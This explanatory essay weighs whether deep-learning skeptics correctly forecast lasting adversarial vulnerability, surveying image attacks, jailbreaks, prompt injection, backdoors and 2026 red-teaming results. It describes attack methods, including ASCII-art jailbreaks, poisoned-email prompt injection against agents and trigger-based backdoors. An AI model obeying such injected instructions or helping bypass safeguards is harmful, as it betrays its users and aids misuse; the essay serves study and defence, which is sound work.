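# Adversarial vulnerability and the forecasts of deep-learning skeptics

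## What are adversarial attacks, and what do deep-learning skeptics believe?

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a machine-learning system misbehave, usually by altering its inputs or training data. Simple attacks on spam filters date from 2004. The subject grew quickly after 2013, when neural networks had just become the leading method for recognising objects in photographs. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that they could make such networks mislabel every picture they tried by making changes a person could hardly see. Researchers have since fooled speech recognisers, malware detectors and chatbots.

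Deep-learning skeptics are researchers who argue that neural networks alone cannot produce reliable intelligence and need symbols, causal models or built-in knowledge. They have long pointed to adversarial vulnerability, which has lasted for more than a decade. Their supporters often call it the skeptics' most accurate forecast.

### Neural networks and symbolic programs

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, describes what it learns as a mapping from inputs to outputs. To train a network to read handwritten digits, engineers show it thousands of images with the correct labels. They don't write rules for recognizing each digit. Instead, an algorithm measures the error in the network's answers, adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many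 times. The language models behind chatbots learn in much the same way, starting with predicting the next piece of a text.

A symbolic system works by explicit rules, logic or search over discrete symbols. For example, a program that multiplies mass by acceleration gives the right force for any mass, including one nobody has tried. In a 1997 experiment, Marcus trained small neural networks to return whatever number they received, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks handled some new even numbers but failed on every odd one, in one case answering 14 for 15. Even numbers in binary always end in 0, so the networks had never been trained to output a final 1. A one-line program that returns its input would have made no mistakes. These networks were tiny by present standards, but the result explains why Marcus and others favour hybrid, or neurosymbolic, systems, which join a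 neural network to a symbolic component.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with a picture of a panda. The network labels the original correctly but mislabels an altered copy that looks identical to the human eye.

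The formal version needs a classifier f, an input x and its correct label y. The attacker looks for a change d such that

f(x + d) ≠ y, with ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

The norm, ‖d‖, measures the size of the change, and epsilon, ε, is the largest change the test allows. The definition needs a limit because otherwise the attacker could swap the panda for a bus, and "bus" would be the right answer. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of attack-resistant image classifiers, uses limits small enough that the correct label should stay the same.

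A common limit is ε = 8/255. A digital photograph usually stores each pixel as three brightness values, for red, green and blue, each a whole number from 0 to 255. At this limit, the attacker may raise or lower any value by at most 8, about 3% of the range, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The norm in this case is the largest change to any single value, so the attacker may change every value in the picture at once and choose the direction separately for each.

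Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error on a fixed set of images. To find d, an attacker who has a copy of the network keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to increase the error. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a fast method that works out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the error, then changes every value by the full ε in that direction. A stronger attack, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps and brings the image back within the limit whenever a step exceeds it. Attackers who have no copy of the network can often build a substitute, attack that, and use the altered image against the real target.

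Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier still gets right when an attacker may alter each one within a stated limit. It can be well below ordinary accuracy, even in models built to resist attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 such models with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, the most robust model was right 93.6% of the time without an attack and 75.28% of the time under attack with a limit of 8/255. The best ordinary network scored 99.5% without an attack.

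### Worst case and average case

Small changes chosen by an adversary can reduce an image classifier's accuracy far more than large random ones. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to images of handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. Changes about a sixteenth of that size, chosen to fool a particular network, lowered that network's accuracy to zero.

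Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the difference into a formula. Ordinary training minimises the average of the error L(x, y) over the examples. Training for robustness minimises the average of

max L(x + d, y), taken over every allowed d.

The measure is still an average over pictures, but it counts only the most damaging change to each one. Croce and colleagues also rank models on blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded images. For that ranking they average over the kinds and degrees of damage, because no attacker chooses the damage.

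A system can serve its ordinary users well and still be helpless against an adversary, so a high success rate for attackers is poor evidence of how often the system fails the rest of the time. Skeptics use "brittleness" for both kinds of failure. They mean failure on inputs only slightly different from those a system handles well, whether or not anyone chose the inputs to cause failure. Marcus's examples include an attack in which researchers defaced stop signs until a network read them as speed-limit signs. They also include a network that failed at the Atari game Breakout after researchers changed the height of the paddle. That was a test of generalisation, and nobody had to search for the most harmful height.

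### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and backdoors

Language models brought new kinds of attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks largely by what the attacker controls and what they want.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | What the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | An input to a finished model | A wrong answer |
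| Jailbreak | The attacker's own requests to a language model | Help that the developer trained or configured the model to refuse |
| Prompt injection | Content that the model reads while working for someone else | Behaviour that goes against the user's wishes |
| Backdoor | Part of the model's training, and later an input that carries a trigger | Behaviour of the attacker's choosing whenever the trigger appears |

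In a jailbreak, the user tries to get around the developer's restrictions on a model. In one method, the user draws a forbidden word with keyboard characters, and a chatbot that refuses the plain word may then answer. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works across many harmful requests, which makes it more useful to an attacker than a trick that works once. Developers respond by training the model to refuse, screening inputs and outputs with classifiers, monitoring use, and banning accounts.

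In prompt injection, the victim is the person the model is working for. A third party plants instructions in a web page or an email, and the model follows them against that person's wishes. The danger is greatest with agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a browser, a code interpreter or an email account. An agent that reads a malicious email might forward private messages to the attacker, or send copies of it to everyone in the address book. Vassilev and colleagues call this *indirect* prompt injection and use "direct" for attacks by the user. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, call it simply prompt injection and contrast it with jailbreaks.

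An attacker plants a backdoor earlier, during training. They might add doctored pictures to the training data so that the finished network behaves normally unless an image contains a trigger such as a small square of white pixels.

Text has no agreed counterpart to the 8/255 limit used for images. A jailbreak can be any length and need not resemble an innocent request, so robust accuracy in the strict sense does not apply. Researchers instead report an attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt succeeds. If an attacker tries each of 50 harmful requests 100 times and succeeds once on each, the success rate is 1% of attempts and 100% of requests. A developer could quote the lower figure and a critic the higher one, and both would be correct.

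### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack is fixed in advance, like a list of jailbreaks that worked on last year's models. An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted to beat a particular defence. The attacker studies the defence, tries an attack, and revises it based on the result. Adaptive attacks better represent a determined opponent, because a defender has to commit to a design before the attacker starts work on it.

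The choice of attack can greatly change how well a defence appears to work. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026) tested defences for web agents against malicious pop-ups. With a defence called SnapGuard in place, the static attack compromised one of the agents in 15.9% of cases, and the adaptive attack in 80.6%. Most of the other defences had so little effect that even the static attack succeeded at least 87% of the time. The gap between attacks was smaller in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), where the strongest static attack on each defence of one small language model succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attack 41.8%.

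Even among attacks on images, measured robustness depends on the strength of the attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network that scored 87.3% without an attacker. With the same limit on the size of the change to each image, Goodfellow's one-step attack cut its accuracy to 56.1%, seven steps of projected gradient descent cut it to 50.0%, and twenty steps cut it to 45.8%. Testing with only the one-step attack would have given a figure about ten points higher than the twenty-step result.

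This is why the evidence for a defence is only as good as the strongest attack tried on it. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly under *every* allowed change, and computing it exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size. Researchers instead run attacks and count the inputs that are still labelled correctly, which gives an upper bound that a better attack can only lower. Mathematical proofs can supply a lower bound, but Croce and colleagues warn that it is often far below the true value. One successful attack therefore proves that a system can fail, but no number of unsuccessful attacks proves that it is robust. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a way to train agents against prompt injection, tested an automated adaptive attack that earned no reward in most of its trials and so had nothing to learn from. Unusually, the paper treats this as a failed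 search rather than as evidence of robustness, and limits its claims to static attacks.

Much of the field has been less careful. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although most had reported attack success rates near zero.

### The skeptics and their remedies

The skeptics differ on what is wrong with deep learning. Marcus is the one most closely identified with the charge that neural networks are "easily fooled", one of ten concerns about deep learning in his 2018 essay. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis have written together on common sense, the everyday knowledge that lets a person see that sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot, not in the pin. Marcus would keep deep learning for perception and add symbolic machinery for inference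 and abstraction. He made the case again in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), arguing that deep learning has set the standard for learning, and symbol manipulation the standard for handling abstractions.

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on cause and effect, wants explicit causal models. He argues that a system can learn from data alone which things occur together, but needs a model of causes to work out what would happen if someone intervened. The cognitive scientists Brenden Lake and Joshua Tenenbaum start from how children learn, and would give machines some of the knowledge that infants seem to have, such as a rough grasp of how objects move and what other people are trying to do. François Chollet, who created the Keras software library for neural networks, favours program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that reproduces a handful of examples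 and then applies it to new cases. Melanie Mitchell, who studies analogy and abstraction, sees the problem as one of concepts and meaning, because a system can label a picture correctly without understanding the label as a person does. Her remedy is less developed than the others'.

These proposals overlap, but if one succeeded, that would not prove the others right. Most of the skeptics do not want to discard neural networks. Marcus calls deep learning one tool among many and concedes that symbolic systems on their own have often been brittle too. Similar complaints predate deep learning. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) likens Marcus's list to the criticisms of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose main target in the 1960s was symbolic AI.

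### Four claims in one forecast

"The skeptics were right that neural networks are easily fooled" can mean any of four things.

1. Neural networks can be fooled. A single verified example is enough to establish this, and Szegedy and colleagues supplied many in 2013.
2. The weakness will last. This is a forecast in the proper sense, and it depends on what would count as a cure. A system that once fell to an amateur in minutes and now takes an expert several days is still vulnerable, though perhaps no longer *easily* fooled.
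3. The weakness has the cause that the skeptics give. Marcus ties it to the failure in his even-number experiment: networks do well close to their training data and break down further out. Goodfellow and colleagues had already proposed a different cause, that networks behave too much like simple linear functions.
4. The skeptics' remedy works. To test this, someone has to attack a hybrid and a comparable neural network equally hard and see which holds up better.

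Evidence for one of these may have no bearing on the others. Networks might stay vulnerable for decades for a reason unrelated to their lack of symbols. A hybrid system might also be no safer than the network inside it. If the network in a self-driving car classifies a defaced stop sign as a speed limit sign, the symbolic component will apply its rules correctly to a false premise, and the car will not stop.

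## What did the skeptics say about brittleness, and when did they say it?

Critics were reporting strange failures in neural networks long before 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples. The critics' statements fall into four kinds, matching the four claims above: observations that networks fail, diagnoses of the cause, forecasts that the failures will last, and remedies. Most are observations or diagnoses. Forecasts are less common, and they mostly concern general reliability rather than deliberate attacks.

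### Odd verbs and odd numbers, 1988 to 2001

In 1988 the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince criticised a neural network that had learned to form English past tenses. The network turned "mail" into "membled" and "tour" into "toureder", mistakes that children rarely if ever make. Thirty years later, Marcus cited these errors as an early problem of the same kind as adversarial examples.

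Marcus ran his even-number experiment in 1997 to test a psychological theory that networks of simple units could explain human thought without rules or symbols. Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, reported that the networks failed on odd numbers even when he changed the learning rate, the order of the examples or the number of hidden units, which sit between the input and the output, or added more layers of these units. In informal tests, people who saw similar examples extended the pattern to odd numbers without trouble.

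His explanation rests on the idea of a training space. An input lies inside this space if each of its features took the same value somewhere in the training examples, even if the combination is new. The networks had seen a 1 in every position except the last, so new even numbers were inside the space and odd numbers were outside it. Back-propagation, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, makes the boundary hard to cross. It changes each weight by

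learning rate × error signal × activation of the unit that feeds the connection.

The last input digit was always 0, so the weights leading from it never changed. The weights leading into each output digit change only in response to the error in that digit. A network that had learned to copy the first nine digits of a number therefore did not generalize to the tenth.

Marcus added that more examples of the same kind would not help. A network that had learned to complete "an X is an X" for 999 words would still fail on the thousandth. This is the nearest his 1998 paper comes to a forecast about scale. He limited the claim to networks that train each connection separately, including the two designs he saw most often in psychology. He proposed a design that can handle symbols and variables, and allowed that researchers might build one out of neural units. In *The Algebraic Mind*, first published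 in 2001, Marcus (2003) treated copying as one of a class of rules, such as doubling a number, that apply to every case and give each case its own answer.

Jeff Elman, a cognitive scientist whose networks were among Marcus's targets, replied the same year in *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure* (Elman, 1998). He accepted the result but called such failures "untroublesome". Experience limits animals in the same way, he argued, since cats raised without seeing horizontal stripes do not develop the brain cells that detect them. He also showed that networks can go beyond their examples in another sense. He trained one on sentences in which "boy" never appeared as the object of a verb. After 10,000 training trials, it predicted "boy" as a possible ending for "the girl talks to", because the word had been used like other words for people in other positions.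 Both men were arguing about how minds generalise, not about security.

### A discovery from within deep learning, 2013 and 2014

In 2012, as deep learning took off, Marcus warned in *The New Yorker* that it was only part of what intelligent machines would need. In the passage from that article that he quoted in 2018, he listed missing abilities such as representing causes, drawing logical inferences and acquiring abstract ideas like "sibling", but did not mention resistance to deliberate deception.

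A year later, researchers who were building the networks discovered adversarial examples. One of Szegedy's co-authors, Ilya Sutskever, had helped create AlexNet, the image classifier whose success in 2012 set off the boom. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that they had expected a network that recognises objects well to withstand small changes to an image, since such changes cannot turn one object into another. Instead, they could use small changes to make AlexNet label one picture after another an ostrich.

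They also checked whether the altered images exploited a quirk of one network. They split 60,000 handwritten digits into two halves, trained separate networks on each half, and altered images to fool a network trained on the first half. When they enlarged the changes somewhat, the same images fooled a network trained on the second half 43% of the time. Random noise of equal size fooled it less than 3% of the time, so the two networks shared some weaknesses despite having no training images in common.

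The team tentatively suggested that adversarial inputs might be so rare that ordinary testing almost never finds one, yet lie close to nearly every ordinary input, much as the rational numbers lie close to every point on a line. They also tentatively proposed mixing adversarial examples into the training data. This reduced a small network's error to below 1.2%, from about 1.3% with the best standard technique, but the test used unaltered digits, so it gave no direct evidence of resistance to attack.

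There has never been much doubt about who discovered adversarial vulnerability. In 2018, Marcus attributed the first observation to Szegedy's team, and in 2026 *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* did the same.

Part of the skeptics' diagnosis also appeared first among robustness researchers, the people who study attacks and defences. In December 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that the results suggested modern classifiers were "not learning the true underlying concepts" behind the correct labels. But simple linear classifiers had the same problem, and the researchers complained that people often took it for a flaw specific to deep networks.

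### Chollet, Marcus and Mitchell, 2017 and 2018

By 2017 skeptics were using adversarial examples as evidence against deep learning. In *The limitations of deep learning*, posted on the Keras blog that May, Chollet took them as a sign of brittleness and of a deep difference between networks and human perception. He argued that a network is a chain of smooth geometric transformations, so it can handle inputs close to its training data, which he called local generalisation, but its outputs soon stop making sense for inputs further away. As a remedy, he proposed systems that learn programs.

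Chollet also wrote that more layers and more data "can only superficially palliate some of these issues". In the essay, this sentence follows a list of tasks that he thought deep learning could not do, such as programming and long-term planning, and comes before he mentions adversarial examples. Out of context, it can be mistaken for a forecast that attacks would survive any increase in scale. He stated explicitly that no amount of data would let a network read a description of a product and produce the code. That forecast has failed, since language models now do this routinely.

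Marcus published his essay on 2 January 2018. Within 72 hours it had started a dispute among deep-learning researchers on Twitter, according to Synced's *Gary Marcus’ Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018). In section 3.9, on whether people can trust networks' answers, Marcus says that networks are "easily fooled" and lists deliberate attacks alongside ordinary mistakes. One attack used a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier took for a rifle. Among the mistakes, a captioning system described a parking sign covered in stickers as a well-stocked refrigerator, and British police software had trouble telling nudes from sand dunes.

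He then credited Szegedy's team as "perhaps" the first to notice the weakness, and added that after four years of active research "no robust solution has been found". These statements describe the field at the end of 2017. Marcus was careful to limit his claims to the present, and put the words "thus far" in nine of his ten section headings. He made no forecast about attacks, though he did make forecasts about other problems. He expected trouble with hierarchical structure to spread to planning and motor control, and saw a good chance that systems for predicting stock prices would eventually fail as the world changed.

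Marcus's diagnosis, in section 3.11, ties fooling to the even-number experiment. To make the connection, he used the idea of a training space more loosely than he had in 1998. Under the original definition, a doctored photograph would usually lie *inside* the space, because each altered pixel has a brightness that the same pixel had in some training picture. In 2018 he wrote instead of a cloud of points around the training examples, and of networks that break down "further out in the periphery". That wording fits the odd numbers better than it fits an altered panda that looks identical to the original. Whether the diagnosis can be made to work is separate from what he predicted.

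From this diagnosis he drew a general conclusion about the future. Deep learning had as yet no general solution for generalising outside the training space, so he thought anyone who wanted artificial general intelligence, by which he meant a system with human-like flexibility, should look to other kinds of solution. A reader could infer that he expected systems to keep being fooled until researchers adopted those solutions. But he did not claim that the hybrids he favoured would resist attack, and they would still rely on deep learning for perception, which had failed on the altered turtles and stop signs.

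When computer scientists reported that year that recognition systems had failed a vision test a child could pass, he told Quanta Magazine (2018) the study was a reminder that "'deep learning' isn't really that deep".

Mitchell came closer to a forecast in a November 2018 essay for *The New York Times*, which a journal reprinted as *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning* (2019). She began with ordinary errors, such as Google Translate rendering a pig's pen as a writing pen. She found adversarial examples "even more worrisome", and attributed both problems to programs not understanding their inputs as people do. She wrote that giving machines such understanding would probably require turning away from ever larger networks and datasets. She made the point more directly in the abstract of the reprint: "Deeper networks and larger datasets alone are not likely" to overcome the barrier.

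Together, these claims imply that larger networks will remain open to attack, because scale alone would not supply the understanding they need to resist it. Mitchell did not state that conclusion explicitly, and she hedged the claim about scale with "likely". Even so, her claims are the best candidate for an advance forecast among the skeptics' writings of these years, because they cover both attacks and scale.

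### Firmer statements, 2019 to 2021

In *Rebooting AI* (2019), Marcus and Davis added more examples, including a foam-covered baseball that a network mistook for an espresso and a banana that was labeled a toaster when a psychedelic sticker was in the picture. They credited these, like the stop sign and the turtle, to the machine-learning researchers who had produced them. The book broadened the skeptics' audience but did not add adversarial examples of their own.

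Chollet made the most absolute statement in October 2019, in a *Nature* feature by the journalist Douglas Heaven that Portside reprinted as *Why Deep-Learning AIs Are so Easy to Fool*: "There are no fixes for the fundamental brittleness of deep neural networks." He used the present tense, but "fundamental" suggests that he did not expect further work on the same methods to fix the problem. His remedy was still to have systems write their own programs. In the same feature, Marcus argued for hybrids. That May, he had co-founded Robust AI to combine deep learning with rule-based techniques in robots.

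In February 2020, Marcus predicted in *The Next Decade in AI* that unless AI systems reason over detailed internal models of the world, "they will forever resemble GPT-2", a language model OpenAI had released the year before. GPT-2 had answered "seventeen" when asked how many frogs were on a log if six were there, two left and three joined. Marcus wrote that such systems would get some things right, but nobody could count on them, especially when circumstances differed from their training data. He saw value in larger datasets and improved architectures but called for a more fundamental rethink.

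This is a forecast that covers scale, and it is about reliability in ordinary use more than resistance to attack. One of Marcus's two opening illustrations is adversarial. Researchers added an irrelevant sentence about a fictional quarterback to an article on the Super Bowl, and a question-answering system gave his name instead of the right one. The other illustration is a school bus lying on its side in the snow, and nobody had altered the bus to exploit a network.

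Marcus's forecast is also conditional, which makes it hard to refute. If a large network trained only on text became reliable, a critic could call the forecast false, but a defender could reply that the network must have formed internal models of the world and so met the condition. To rule out that reply, Marcus would have had to say in advance how to tell whether a system has such models, independently of how well it performs.

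Mitchell became more cautious about the causes of brittleness. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021), she wrote that researchers still did not completely understand why deep networks were brittle and vulnerable. She traced part of the brittleness to shortcut learning, in which a network picks up a statistical pattern that gives the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. She still thought it clear that these systems lacked human-like understanding. But she now described it as "a matter of debate" whether more layers and more data could supply it, whereas her 2018 argument had depended on the answer being no, or at least probably no.

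### Marcus's report card, 2022 to 2025

Marcus's most famous forecast is the title of his 2022 essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He graded the essay himself in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* (2024), marking most of about twenty statements from it "still true" and a few "pending" or open. Overall, he judged the essay "right on the money". He conceded immense progress, citing GPT-4 among others, but said the essay had been about obstacles to general intelligence and why scaling would not be enough.

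None of the statements Marcus chose to grade concerns adversarial examples. The closest is a complaint that current systems "frequently succumb to stupid errors", which can happen without an attacker. He mentioned attacks once, in an aside on toxic language, noting that jailbreaks could easily elicit it but that it had become less common in ordinary use. He was describing systems that had improved for ordinary users but remained easy for an adversary to exploit, a distinction he had not made in his general forecasts of unreliability. Persistent vulnerability to attack may have been the skeptics' best prediction, but Marcus did not claim it as such in 2024.

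He returned to the even-number experiment in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, an interview with the writer Leah Hoffmann published around early 2025. He now described it as an early example of distribution shift, the standard term for a difference between the data a system learns from and the data it is later used on. He said recent work by six Apple researchers had shown "basically" the same thing in current models, which still broke down on data far enough from their training data. He again proposed combining neural networks with classical AI.

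He complained in the interview that nobody can rely on a language model to follow an instruction, such as not to lie. Jailbreaks and prompt injection both depend on that kind of unreliability, but he did not discuss attacks. He was explaining why models fail when nobody is trying to trick them.

### What robustness researchers expected

A forecast that attacks would continue is more impressive if well-informed people expected them to stop. Before 2013, some researchers, including Szegedy's team, evidently assumed that networks were robust. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said in Heaven's feature that the mistakes were of a type "we would not have imagined". The skeptics deserve little credit for foreseeing these mistakes, since their writings before 2013 predicted other kinds of failure.

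Soon after the discovery of adversarial examples, researchers working on the problem regarded it as hard. In about 2015, Goodfellow called it "a recalcitrant problem" in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, an article for the website KDnuggets. He had tried several standard techniques without success, including averaging the answers of several models, adding noise during training, and showing a network several views of the same image. He still considered a solution possible in principle, because the same images do not confuse people. He wanted models to classify altered images correctly, and found it unsatisfying merely to detect them and refuse to process them.

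Goodfellow also disagreed with the skeptics about the source of the problem. He and his colleagues had fooled every kind of model they tested, including nearest neighbour, a simple method that labels a new case by finding the most similar known ones. The most resistant technique they had studied was deep learning with adversarial examples added to the training data. This evidence suggested that moving away from neural networks would not obviously solve the problem, though he did not report testing a symbolic or hybrid system.

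Many researchers were still trying to defend networks when Marcus wrote that no robust solution existed, so his claim would have surprised few people in the field. In January 2018, a leading machine-learning conference accepted 11 papers on defending against attacks or detecting them, according to a news report that Zeus News reposted. The report described defence as "proving to be a challenge".

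In late 2019, Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley who had worked on the stop-sign attack, told Heaven that defence was "very, very difficult". Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student there, had come to see the failures as a sign that networks are fundamentally brittle, and warned that training a network against one attack could weaken it against others. Researchers at DeepMind were more hopeful, and proposed adding a requirement to training that small changes to an input should not change the output.

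Researchers disagreed more sharply about the remedy. In the *Nature* feature, Bengio gave a diagnosis much like Mitchell's, that networks lack a good model of what matters in a picture, whereas a person still sees a lion because of its ears, tail and mane. But he wanted AI systems to acquire that knowledge by exploring and experimenting in rich environments, while Marcus wanted engineers to combine networks with explicit rules.

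## How easily are neural networks fooled now?

How easily a neural network is fooled depends on the network and on how much its developer has done to defend it. A standard attack still fools an unprotected image classifier on every picture, but the best-defended classifier gets nearly three in four right under attack. Language models vary even more. In 2026, low-skill attackers got past one model's safeguards almost every time, while two other models resisted all 1,500 attacks in a different test.

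### Image classifiers since 2017

Researchers have measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in much the same way since 2017, with the limit set at 8/255. RobustBench runs AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, on every model it ranks, and lowers a model's score if someone finds an attack that works better. The table lists the most robust model from each year with a new record, based on the April 2026 ranking.

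| Model | Accuracy without an attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no defence | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Best of 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best of 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Best of 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best of 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| Best of 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Best of 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Mądry and colleagues trained the 2017 model on adversarial examples. Robust accuracy rose by almost 22 points over the next three years, then by less than eight in the four years after that. The 2024 record still stood in April 2026, but this may be weak evidence of a limit. None of the 98 defended models in the ranking dates from 2025 or 2026, so researchers may have moved on to other problems.

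Bunzel reported a top score of 75.28% for a different model from 2024, but that was its score under AutoAttack alone. An attack better suited to the model's design lowers the score to 73.10%, which puts the model in second place.

Other defences have lost far more than two points. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye and colleagues (2018) tested nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year and got around seven. Those seven had stopped standard attacks by interfering with the calculation the attacks use to choose their changes, but the networks were still vulnerable. Four defences from 2019 and 2020 remain in the RobustBench ranking with robust accuracy below 2%.

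Some researchers now guard against this mistake from the start. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) proposed a new final stage for image classifiers, warned that standard attacks would overstate its robustness, and devised a tougher test for it.

Even a perfect classifier might not reach 100% on this benchmark. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained the model that holds the record and found that people also misread many of the altered pictures that fooled it. The 8/255 limit is supposed to leave the correct label unchanged, but in these small photographs an attacker can sometimes obscure the object while staying within the limit. Some of the remaining 26% are therefore poor tests of the model, and the record-holder is closer to human performance than its score suggests. Bartoldson and colleagues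 want future tests to check that an altered picture still has a right answer.

Robust models have also become better at classifying unaltered pictures. On these, the 2017 model scored more than seven points below the table's undefended network, and the 2024 model scored about one point below it. But the best ordinary networks have reached 99.5%, so the record-holder makes more than 12 times as many mistakes as they do. Part of that gap comes from differences in design. Bunzel found that defended CIFAR-10 models scored 12.0 points below the best ordinary network on average, but only 7.6 points below ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

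CIFAR-10 is also an easy test, with only ten categories. The defended models that Bunzel compared averaged 53.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 32.1% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, with the same limit on the attacker's changes. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the average was 46.7%, although the attacker could change each pixel value by only half as much.

### Chatbots in 2024 and 2026

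Language models have no comparable series of scores, but Matt Fredrikson, who runs the security company Gray Swan, has described how they have changed. Gray Swan holds public contests for red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports his account of the first contest, in September 2024, in which the most successful contestant was a lawyer from Melbourne. Contestants often broke open-source models from Chinese companies within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but a clever red-teamer could usually break them within about a day.

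Fredrikson said developers have since made their models substantially more robust. He also said red-teaming now takes much more technical skill, though this is partly because the contests have moved from chatbots to agents, which are more complicated to set up and attack. Gray Swan tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so Fredrikson knows the field well but has a commercial interest in it.

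Not every model has improved. In May 2026 the Berkeley research nonprofit FAR.AI published a test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to *Security Stress Test* (2026), low-skill attackers got past the model's built-in safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every field tested, including chemical and biological weapons. A public jailbreak for the previous version still worked without changes.

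### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI then compared the leading models of four companies. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. They wrote the requests with help from a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 static attacks. Of these, 1,000 were random combinations, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500.

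An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one field. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team first tried each attack on eight requests per field. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 new requests, and if it again worked on at least half, they tried it on all 72.

| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
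|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200, if one exists |

The prices of $58 and $278 apply only to the random search. For each model, the team divided the cost of the search by the number of universal jailbreaks it produced. Getting the much larger numbers in the expert column required someone who already knew which techniques tend to work.

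Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who wants a universal jailbreak in only one field and stops after finding it. Outside biology, the estimates were $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All these prices assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

The reported number of successful attacks is probably too low. Another language model graded the answers, and the team checked its grades against human judgement on 600 of them. The model missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes.

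Results also varied by field, even for the same model. The random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. Ten of the expert's attacks on an earlier model, Grok 4.3, were for biology. None of those ten worked on Grok 4.5, although it was about as weak as Grok 4.3 or weaker in the other four fields. The grader was least reliable in biology, where it missed a third of the real jailbreaks, so some may have gone unnoticed.

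The attacks were static, so the zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol do not show that either model would withstand an attacker who adapts. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because of their cost, but noted that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static attacks stop making progress. They also tested the models only in conversation, not as agents, and did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

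*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) describes the result for the two strongest models as "not a certificate of safety". It also notes that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others. For an attacker who needs only information that all four models have, the weakest safeguards among them matter more than the strongest.

### Gray Swan's contest

Contests with human attackers can show what happens when people adapt their attacks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the results of a contest that ran from 16 to 27 November 2026. The 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attack attempts on 26 models and succeeded 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. Among the 24 models that Gray Swan ranked, the success rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

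Gray Swan counts each message from a participant in this contest as one attempt, so a conversation of 20 messages that ends in a break has a success rate of 5%. The rates would be higher if it counted whole conversations.

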